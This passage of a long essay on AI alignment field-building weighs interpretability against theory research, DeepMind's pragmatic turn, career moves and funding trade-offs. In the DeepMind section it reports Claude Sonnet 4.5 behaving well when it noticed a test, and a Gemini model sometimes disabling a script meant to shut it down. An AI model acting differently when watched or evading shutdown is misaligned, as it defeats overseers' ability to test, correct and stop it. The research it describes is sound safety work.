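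Several commenters disagreed. One thought that nobody had yet used interpretability to improve capabilities much, and that people choose it because they can make progress. In their view, it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, whereas most work that could help align much more capable AI is miserable to do day after day. This commenter often accuses the field of streetlighting, but saw no need to explain it by the companies' motives. Another, who had talked to a fair number of people who joined the field to do interpretability, said it simply looked cleaner and less weird to them, especially to academics.

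A third commenter suggested that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs, which pay extremely well, and that companies like to sponsor junior positions in it because they know how to judge the work. Someone else doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers hoping to move them to capabilities, but thought newcomers probably have their own later careers in mind.

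These explanations are partly about different people. Quick feedback can explain why students apply, and commercial value can explain why companies create the jobs. There is some evidence that companies see commercial value. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has written that interpretability could help where the law requires an explanation for a decision, such as some financial assessments, and could help scientists understand what models have learned about DNA and proteins. But commercial value doesn't explain why people spent weekends on tiny networks that no company would sell. The post's author accepted that ease of entry was a major cause and might be the main one.

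If newcomers choose interpretability mainly because it is easy to enter, a good problem list could probably attract them to another subject too. If they mainly want machine learning jobs, a problem list for agent foundations would attract far fewer people, and we should expect more interpretability researchers to leave safety altogether.

### DeepMind changes direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks meant to split a model's internal activity into separate concepts that a person can recognise. The team measured its progress by how accurately the concepts, added back together, reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but looking back, the team felt that in the first six months it had learned little about whether the method would make models understandable.

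The team learned more from practical tests. One was to detect harmful requests that users had disguised with a new jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, did better than the sparse autoencoders. Like any approachable project, the autoencoder work had a clear method and quick feedback, but for a while the researchers learned little from that feedback about what they wanted to know. They gave the technique a lower priority in 2025. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reported this as DeepMind moving away from mechanistic interpretability as a whole, which goes further than the team's own account.

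In December 2025 the team did announce a larger change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team gave up its own goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now recommends that researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, find a task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. It also recommends that they usually drop a direction that shows no promise within about two weeks.

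Its main example comes from Anthropic. The company's tests had found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used the difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model was running, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. DeepMind doesn't count the work as mechanistic interpretability because it didn't explain how the model functions, but people used to working with a model's internals were the right people to do it.

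DeepMind argues from cases like this that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to important problems that few people work on. These skills include manipulating a model's internals, investigating one odd behaviour in depth, and testing several explanations when nobody knows the right answer. In another project, the team investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified this in the prompt. After that, the model always complied. The researchers needed none of their special tools, so their habit of testing explanations was probably what carried over.

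However, the new problems are close to the old ones. The team kept the same employer, colleagues and computers, and went on experimenting with language models. This was a much smaller move than leaving interpretability for ELK, and we can't tell from it whether the same people would do well at theory.

### Ngo's objection

In the comments, Richard Ngo criticised the change. He thought people are steered away from major discoveries when they ask how their work will have an impact, whether it suits their comparative advantage and whether it will produce results within ten years. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world before he had worked it out. More broadly, Ngo complained that most of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. He thought the older theorists at MIRI had mostly given up too, but at least knew what they had given up on. He feared that the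 next generation would give up on understanding intelligence without ever finding out what that involved.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that plenty of people simply believe ordinary, incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. He said nearly all progress happens that way, so anyone who thinks it could work here should lean towards it. Ngo then clarified his position by distinguishing safety work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians, engineering that tries to make models safer, and science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more of the science. He thought ambitious interpretability had been science, and that the pragmatic version was meant to be engineering but could turn into persuasion. Shah still expected the engineering to do substantial good overall, and pointed out that Ngo was counting as engineering a lot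 of what most people call science.

Ngo also said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. By that standard, DeepMind's researchers had been working on one of the right problems and then left it. Ngo's career advice was that hands-on experience might let people step back and think at a higher level. Nanda's team had that experience by 2025, but it chose work with more feedback.

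The team had expected an objection like this. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue with it, though the team's own members disagree about how much to do. But the team has the impression that curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it so much. It admits it can't easily tell whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. One commenter had a different worry, that curiosity also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

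### People who left

Daniel Tan's *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) gives the most detailed account of leaving the field. Tan joined the training phase of Nanda's MATS group convinced that sparse autoencoders would let people understand language models from end to end. He looked for the mechanism that makes a small model refuse harmful requests and largely found nothing interesting. After six months he concluded that the insides of models are messier than the available theories allow. He also blamed his own poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but mostly he found that he didn't enjoy improving the methods and wanted to know about models' goals and beliefs.

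Tan moved from one experimental subject to another when he returned to MATS to work with Owain Evans, who studies how language models think by training them and observing what they do. He had learned from interpretability not to fool himself and to get to a first presentable graph quickly, both of which he found very valuable. He had learned little there about training or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments. This counts somewhat against the idea that interpretability is mainly a route to machine learning jobs, though he warned that he was only one case.

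He also said that, in his experience, interpretability researchers tend to drift towards questions that make sense only to one another and to look for interpretability-based answers to everything. He thought that sparse autoencoder work done outside a big company would probably interest only people in the field. If he is right, someone who stays for years becomes less employable elsewhere, and the best time to leave is early. He recommended talking regularly to people who work on other things.

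Cody Rushing, one of Nanda's MATS fellows, went to Redwood Research to work on control, and Nanda thinks this was a good outcome. Redwood had previously worked on interpretability and stopped. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* suggests that Redwood may have found it could usually achieve its goals better without interpretability.

Moves to theory are much harder to find. One example is Gabriel Wu, who went from an interpretability bootcamp to ARC. But nobody who made such a move seems to have written about what carried over, the way Tan did about his own move.

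Nanda's account of what he has learned gives some reason to doubt that interpretability leads researchers to the hard problems. He came from mathematics and likes elegant, principled ideas, but he told 80,000 Hours that this taste had often misled him in interpretability. He now tells people to do the obvious thing first, check every claim against a concrete task, and assume that most hypotheses are false. A theorist could use that scepticism. But ELK has no such task, and someone who has spent three years learning to distrust ideas that can't be checked this way might reasonably refuse to work on it.

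### Putting interpretability into the formula

The break-even formula compares s/(x + s), the share of entrants who eventually move to hard problems, with d, the displacement share. Hubinger counts interpretability as a hard problem, and Ngo counted its ambitious form as one. If interpretability is a hard problem, people who enter it don't need to switch, and what matters is how many of them work on the hard part. Nanda thinks the most ambitious version hasn't worked out.

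If only theory, such as ELK and agent foundations, counts as the hard problems, the moves by Tan, Rushing and DeepMind's team don't count, because they were all from one approachable subject to another. Wu's move is the clearest relevant case. If one person a year makes a move like his, out of the 122 people McAleese counted at interpretability organisations, the switching rate, s, is about 0.8%. If another 10% leave each year for other reasons, about 7.6% of entrants eventually reach theory, which is also the break-even value of d.

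Data from MATS give some evidence about d. MATS asked its winter 2023-24 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without the programme. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said independent alignment research with one. So roughly 37% would most likely have done alignment research anyway, though MATS did not ask what kind. The table shows how much depends on the kind of research they would have done, assuming that interpretability entrants resemble the whole cohort and that the other 63% would not have chosen theory.

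| Share of the 37% who would have chosen theory | Displacement share, d | Net effect on theory per 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 3.7% | 4 more people |
| One in five | 7.4% | About zero |
| One in three | 12.3% | 5 fewer people |

All three rows seem possible. Nanda's remark that many people in interpretability would otherwise not be in safety at all and his view that researchers aren't interchangeable both point towards the top row. Someone who needs feedback every few days would probably not have lasted long on ELK. If researchers aren't interchangeable, few people in interpretability will move to theory later, so s could be even lower than 0.8%. If Nanda is right, making interpretability easy to enter probably had little effect on the number of people working on theory, and it affected theory mainly through places and money, as in the MATS winter when there weren't enough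 for everyone.

Looking up Nanda's former fellows would give a better estimate of s. He had supervised about 50 people at MATS by July 2025, and most of them presumably publish under their own names. If they finished two years ago on average, and 5% a year move to theory, about five should be working on it now. At 0.8% a year, there should be one at most. The count wouldn't help estimate d, and 50 people chosen by one mentor may not be typical. But it could distinguish those two rates, and it would take someone a few days.

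## How to choose a first project or design a programme

Newcomers usually know what they would do without an approachable project, since it is what they will do next month if they don't get the fellowship, while a funder can only guess. If a newcomer would otherwise take a job at a bank, the project takes nothing away from the hard problems, but if they would spend a year on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the project may well replace that work.

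### What to start on

The best argument for an approachable first project may be that a published paper is a useful credential. A researcher who commented under *The Field of AI Alignment* thought one good paper was well worth having, because it shows that its author can do safety research and makes later applications easier. But they thought almost all junior researchers chase papers for longer than they should. They had stopped six months earlier and were much happier, and would have stopped sooner if their short-term grants hadn't required visible progress. They advised anyone with secure funding, such as a doctoral student, to spend more time learning at the start, because hard problems require a deeper understanding than most fellowship projects do.

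The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long theory seminar held in 2026, give a newer reason to start on the hard problems. AI systems are improving fastest at well-specified problems whose answers are easy to check, so the organisers expect progress to depend increasingly on people who can work out which questions to ask. If they are right, the technical skills that approachable projects teach will lose value sooner than they used to. But the organisers count technical mathematics among the things AI now does well, so their argument favours conceptual work rather than theory in general.

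Newcomers who can't decide could try a hard problem for a month or two before applying for anything. Lena's six weeks on ELK produced nothing, which is normal, and she learned very little from them about whether she could ever make progress. A trial like this is more useful for finding out whether newcomers still want to think about the problem after their first five ideas have failed.

### Building and breaking proposals

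Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* is for people who choose to work on the hard problem. He worked on it for about a decade and has mentored others, with what he calls unknown success. He offers the advice without evidence and doesn't especially recommend this path. He thinks stopping research on more capable AI matters more, and that finding ways to increase human intelligence would be a better investment.

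The exercise he stresses most is a game called builder/breaker. The player proposes a complete scheme for making a useful and safe AI, then looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. He suggests breaking five schemes, doing something else for a while, then breaking one or two more of your own and some from the literature. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

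For example, a newcomer might propose letting an AI do alignment research while people check the work and use only the parts they approve of. The breaker answers that people can't reliably judge research they couldn't have done themselves. The builder then adds a second AI to check the first, so the scheme now depends on whether the second AI is honest. Someone who worked on only one of the AIs could leave the difficulty to whoever was building the other. Benson-Tilsen calls this a shell game, and it is why he tells beginners to work on complete schemes instead of components.

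After a scheme fails, he wants the player to draw a much wider conclusion than seems justified, and then to attack that conclusion too. In this example, the conclusion might be that no scheme can work if people have to check answers they couldn't have produced. That is too strong, because a mathematician can check a proof they would never have found. A better version is that answers must come in a form people can check step by step, which at least gives the player something to look for in the next scheme.

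Benson-Tilsen also advises reading very little beyond Yudkowsky's less mathematical technical writing on alignment, because he thinks the field never managed to state its problems well, so nobody can look them up. He warns newcomers that they already rely on other people's answers to background questions, and that some go years without examining them, by which time their whole research career depends on those answers. He thinks mentors should give firm but abstract advice, as when a climbing coach tells someone to vary their attempts more instead of telling them where to put their foot.

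One objection to the game is that its only feedback comes from argument. A commenter under Wentworth's essay quoted Conor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Another commenter replied that people can tell whether ideas about minds make sense if they think hard enough, and that the field isn't using most of the feedback available in this way. Leahy's worry seems better supported, because theorists have been thinking hard for many years and still disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Still, even someone who spends the rest of the week on experiments can learn how proposals fail by playing the game for an afternoon.

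### Admitting the price

Illegible work on the hard problems brings researchers less money and mentoring, and Benson-Tilsen says they can make up for some of this by doing more legible work alongside it. He thinks people often make unnecessary sacrifices and would have been happier and more productive without them. He advises them to keep a way out wherever they can.

A theorist who spends two days a week on experiments keeps a way out, with a publication record and a mentor who can write a reference. But experiments have deadlines and work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) doesn't, so the experiments will tend to spread into the other three days. The split probably needs protecting, for example by giving the theory a fixed month at a time.

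He thinks the worst choice is to take a job loosely related to the hard problems and then convince yourself that it addresses them. He would much prefer people to say they don't want to make the sacrifices that the hard problems require, which he considers completely fine. This honesty also helps others, because a newcomer who hears experienced researchers describe easier work as the hard part may never learn that the harder problems exist.

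### Signs of having settled

Before starting an approachable project, a researcher can write down what it should teach them, which hard problem they hope to use that on, and a date to review the plan. Lena might have written that she wanted to learn to run experiments and recognise a failing idea before going back to ELK, and that in twelve months she would decide whether to move on. Ideally, the date should come before the next job offer or grant extension, because it is harder to think clearly about leaving with a contract in front of you.

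The note is useful because people's reasons tend to change. At first, Lena says she plants secrets in models to practise for ELK. A year later, she says ELK researchers will need her tools, and after three years, that today's models are dangerous enough to deserve attention themselves. Each reason could be true, but if her reason has changed twice and her work hasn't changed, the reasons probably aren't why she keeps doing it.

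Another sign is that every project extends the one before. One extension is often sensible, and scientists generally do better when they stay close to their earlier work. But a researcher on her fourth such project could usefully ask whether she would choose it today if she hadn't done the other three.

A dated note also helps other people a little, because it shows which reasons came before the work. It can't show that someone was wrong to change their mind. Daniel Tan left interpretability after six months because he had learned what was wrong with his first plan. His original note would have been out of date too, but his work changed along with his reasons.

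### Recruiting physicists and mathematicians

Wentworth proposes that the field recruit different people. He says physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see at once where they could start, while most newcomers can't. He has tried training people who lack the background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He cares less about the credential itself, since he has only an undergraduate degree, but he thinks doctorates in almost all other technical fields, including machine learning, don't give people the same general skill.

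His main example is the people at ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment. He thought most of them were in no danger of flinching from the hard problems, and that many were making progress. But people who attend such a conference are mostly in the field already, so we can't infer from them how a physicist recruited from outside would do.

One commenter on Wentworth's essay had tried something similar, organising an event around a hard alignment problem and inviting mathematics olympiad medallists and students from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. The people who succeeded in the field over the long term were those who already cared about the problem, had read about it and were willing to share their work, rather than the most brilliant students. The commenter admitted that these recruits may have been too young to test Wentworth's idea. They also mentioned a well-known theoretical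 computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI and, in their view, mostly applied the techniques he already knew.

Several programmes now recruit this way. PIBBSS, whose parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, pairs researchers from other fields, usually with a doctorate or more, with alignment mentors for three months. The *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship reports that PIBBSS added an affiliate programme in January 2024 so that some fellows could continue for longer. PIBBSS also ran a six-week residency for mathematicians and physicists with Iliad, the organisation behind the ILIAD conference. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* lists stipends of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority.

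In 2026 Iliad replaced the residency with a taught course, the Intensive, and a three-month fellowship. Iliad says good work on the course is one way into the fellowship. The course takes up five days a week for a month, and its modules include agent foundations, the theory of how networks learn, and proofs about AI debate. Students get $5,000 towards travel and housing. According to Iliad, 40 people applied for the April course and 16 took part. One enquirer had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves some linear algebra and analysis, and the organisers told them they would probably have got in.

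That is a long way below the level of a physics postdoc. Applications to the course had only been open for a short time, so 40 isn't a good measure of how many mathematicians are interested, and far more people ticked MATS's theory box for the summer. But Iliad clearly wasn't turning away many physicists that spring, and a programme that wants them will probably have to look for them in physics departments.

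About 20 people helped to write the course, and Iliad (2026) put the materials online for anyone to teach from. Students mostly liked and recommended the April course, though the teaching was uneven and some doubted the choice of topics. After only a few months, nobody can yet say whether its students will work on hard problems. To know whether the course made any difference, Iliad would need a record of their plans from before it began.

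### Separate venues

Wentworth also wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the rest of the field, so that other people notice and build on progress on the hard problems. ILIAD is again his example. Iliad (2025) reports that about 120 people attended the first conference, in Berkeley in 2024, and that the organisers then published nine workshop papers. Publication took more than eight months, four times as long as they thought it should, partly because they lacked experience and assigned reviewers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Their biggest worry had been that too few people would submit work, but enough did.

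Conferences are also cheap. Open Philanthropy recommended $326,630 for the 2025 conference, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*. That would pay the living and computing costs of about eight MATS fellows for three months. Iliad announced plans for an August 2026 conference of 150 to 200 people, with free tickets and sessions proposed by the participants. These figures show that theorists want to meet each other, but not that the conferences led anyone to begin working on a hard problem.

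The argument against separation is that the field has tried it, with mixed results. Kosoy, commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with important progress on agent foundations, but thinks it was something of an echo chamber and neglected earlier research out of hubris. Outsiders were also put off. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed how to make theory more useful to people who run experiments, and argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected.

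A separate venue can still share judges with the wider field, and the new Alignment Journal seems to have found a reasonable compromise. Its editors include Kosoy, but also a neuroscientist who studies deep learning and the leader of a team at Google DeepMind. They want papers whose main claim would still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark. They will reject benchmark papers without review, and will do the same with most interpretability papers unless the authors state formally what such findings can establish.

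They also want negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can say why they failed. This would help people like Wentworth's Alice, who spent months on ELK and finished with nothing to publish. If she could explain precisely why her approach had to fail, she would have a paper to show funders. The paper would also stop others from trying the same thing. A commenter on Wentworth's essay recalled that cognitive neuroscientists wasted a great deal of effort repeating studies that others had tried and never reported.

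### Longer grants

Almost every programme that recruits theorists still lasts about three months. Iliad's autumn fellowship ran from September to December, and in the summer Iliad added three more intakes of 11 to 14 weeks, explaining that "timelines are short" and the field should bring people in as soon as possible. That makes sense if you expect much more capable AI within a few years, but Alice needed about three months to find out that she was getting nowhere.

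The AFFINE seminar tried to remove the pressure for results. Its organisers invited 30 people for a month and told them that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it. They tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted and gave them that. The organisers think they solved this by telling participants plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and shouldn't attempt anything they could make significant headway on in a month. Participants then spent most of their time explaining things to each other at whiteboards.

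A month after the seminar, participants rated it 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on how they understood the alignment problem. People who choose to spend a month on theory would probably enjoy it anyway, and the organisers warn against reading much into the numbers. It seems more useful to know that participants expected to be secretly marked, even at a retreat whose whole purpose was open-ended thinking. A researcher with a renewable one-year grant will surely expect the same, whatever the funder promises. A funder that doesn't want early results probably has to pay for the full two years at the start.

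In 2024 a commenter defending MATS agreed with Benson-Tilsen that some fellows should be able to explore for a year or two without applying for another grant every six months. MATS is about to try something close to this with its new Residency, which will take up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months. Applications closed in October 2026, and the first residents should start early in 2027. One track is for professors and other experienced researchers moving into safety, another offers a two-year staff post for developing an independent agenda, and a third is for people founding new organisations or agendas.

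The residency is for people with a substantial body of work, and MATS expects every resident to leave with more work that others can review. The funding is easier to defend because somebody has already seen what these people can do, but the requirement excludes a 23-year-old like Lena. The residency isn't specifically for theory, so whether it sends people to the hard problems will depend on whom MATS picks. A commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out, without having a solution, that if good work can look like no progress for years, nobody knows whom to fund or how to justify it.

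### Twenty fellowships or five theory posts

Suppose a funder has about $750,000 and wants as much work on theory as possible. It could fund 20 three-month fellowships on approachable projects, which would cost $780,000 at the $13,000 a month that MATS allows each fellow for living and computing costs. Or it could fund five theorists for two years, which would cost $720,000 at the $6,000 a month that Iliad offered its autumn fellows. Neither sum includes mentors, staff or offices.

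For this example, assume that:

- 10% of the people on approachable projects leave the field each year.
- 7.5% of the fellows, or 1.5 of the 20, would have started on theory if nobody had offered them a fellowship.
- Those people, and any fellows who later switch to theory, work on it for four years.
- Two of the five theorists would have done the same work anyway, perhaps on savings or a university salary.
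- The other three stop when the money does.

The theory posts then add three people for two years each, or six years of work. The fellowships add

20 × (s/(x + s) − d) × 4 years

where s is the share who switch to theory each year, and x and d are the 10% and 7.5% above. The last column of the table treats work as losing 20% of its value for each year of delay, as in the models built for the Center for AI Safety.

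| Option | Years of theory added | Years added, if delay costs 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fellowships, 0.8% switch each year | About 0 | −2.7 |
| 20 fellowships, 1.8% switch each year | 6 | −1.2 |
| 20 fellowships, 5% switch each year | 21 | 3.1 |
| 5 theory posts | 6 | 4.8 |

If 0.8% of interpretability researchers move to theory each year, or roughly one person, the fellowships add nothing. They match the theory posts only if about 1.8% switch each year. If delay is harmful, they need more than 6% to switch, because fellows move to theory years later, whereas the people they displaced would have started at once.

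The result depends on who gets the theory posts. If four of the five people would have done the work anyway, the posts add only two years of theory work, and the fellowships match that with a switching rate of 1.1%, not counting losses from delay. If all five are new to theory and stay for four years, the fellowships need a switching rate of 4.8%. The first case is more likely because Resolution, the large new theory organisation, is hiring experienced theorists. The funder should therefore ask candidates what they will do if they don't get the post, and prefer those who would choose a different career.

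The displacement share could also be wrong. It rests on the estimate that 37% of MATS fellows would have done alignment research anyway, but MATS (2024) let fellows give more than one answer, so the true share may be lower, which would strengthen the case for the fellowships.

This comparison leaves out the value of the approachable work itself. By Hubinger's list of hard problems, some of the 20 fellows would be working on a hard problem from their first day, and the fellowships would come out well ahead. A funder who agrees with Wei Dai that solving well-understood problems makes dangerous deployment happen sooner would rate the fellowships lower.

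The funder could also combine short fellowships with two-year posts. Ten three-month theory fellowships at Iliad's rate cost $180,000, and two-year posts for the best four fellows cost $576,000, for a total of $756,000. The funder loses one post but sees people work before committing to them, which is very useful because applications are a poor guide to research ability. Fellows competing for the posts might spend their three months producing something that looks good, so the funder would have to judge them on how well they find the faults in their own proposals.

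### What to record

Whichever option it chooses, the funder could replace some of these guesses by asking all applicants which problem they would most like to work on, what they will do if they don't get a place, and whether it may look them up later. It could then record what each applicant is working on after two and five years, and score each topic against both Wentworth's and Hubinger's lists of hard problems.

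With only 20 fellows, one person's decision could make almost any switching rate look right. MATS has more than 630 alumni. Two years after finishing, about ten should have moved to theory if 0.8% switch each year, and nearly 60 if 5% do. That difference would show up even if many alumni were hard to trace.
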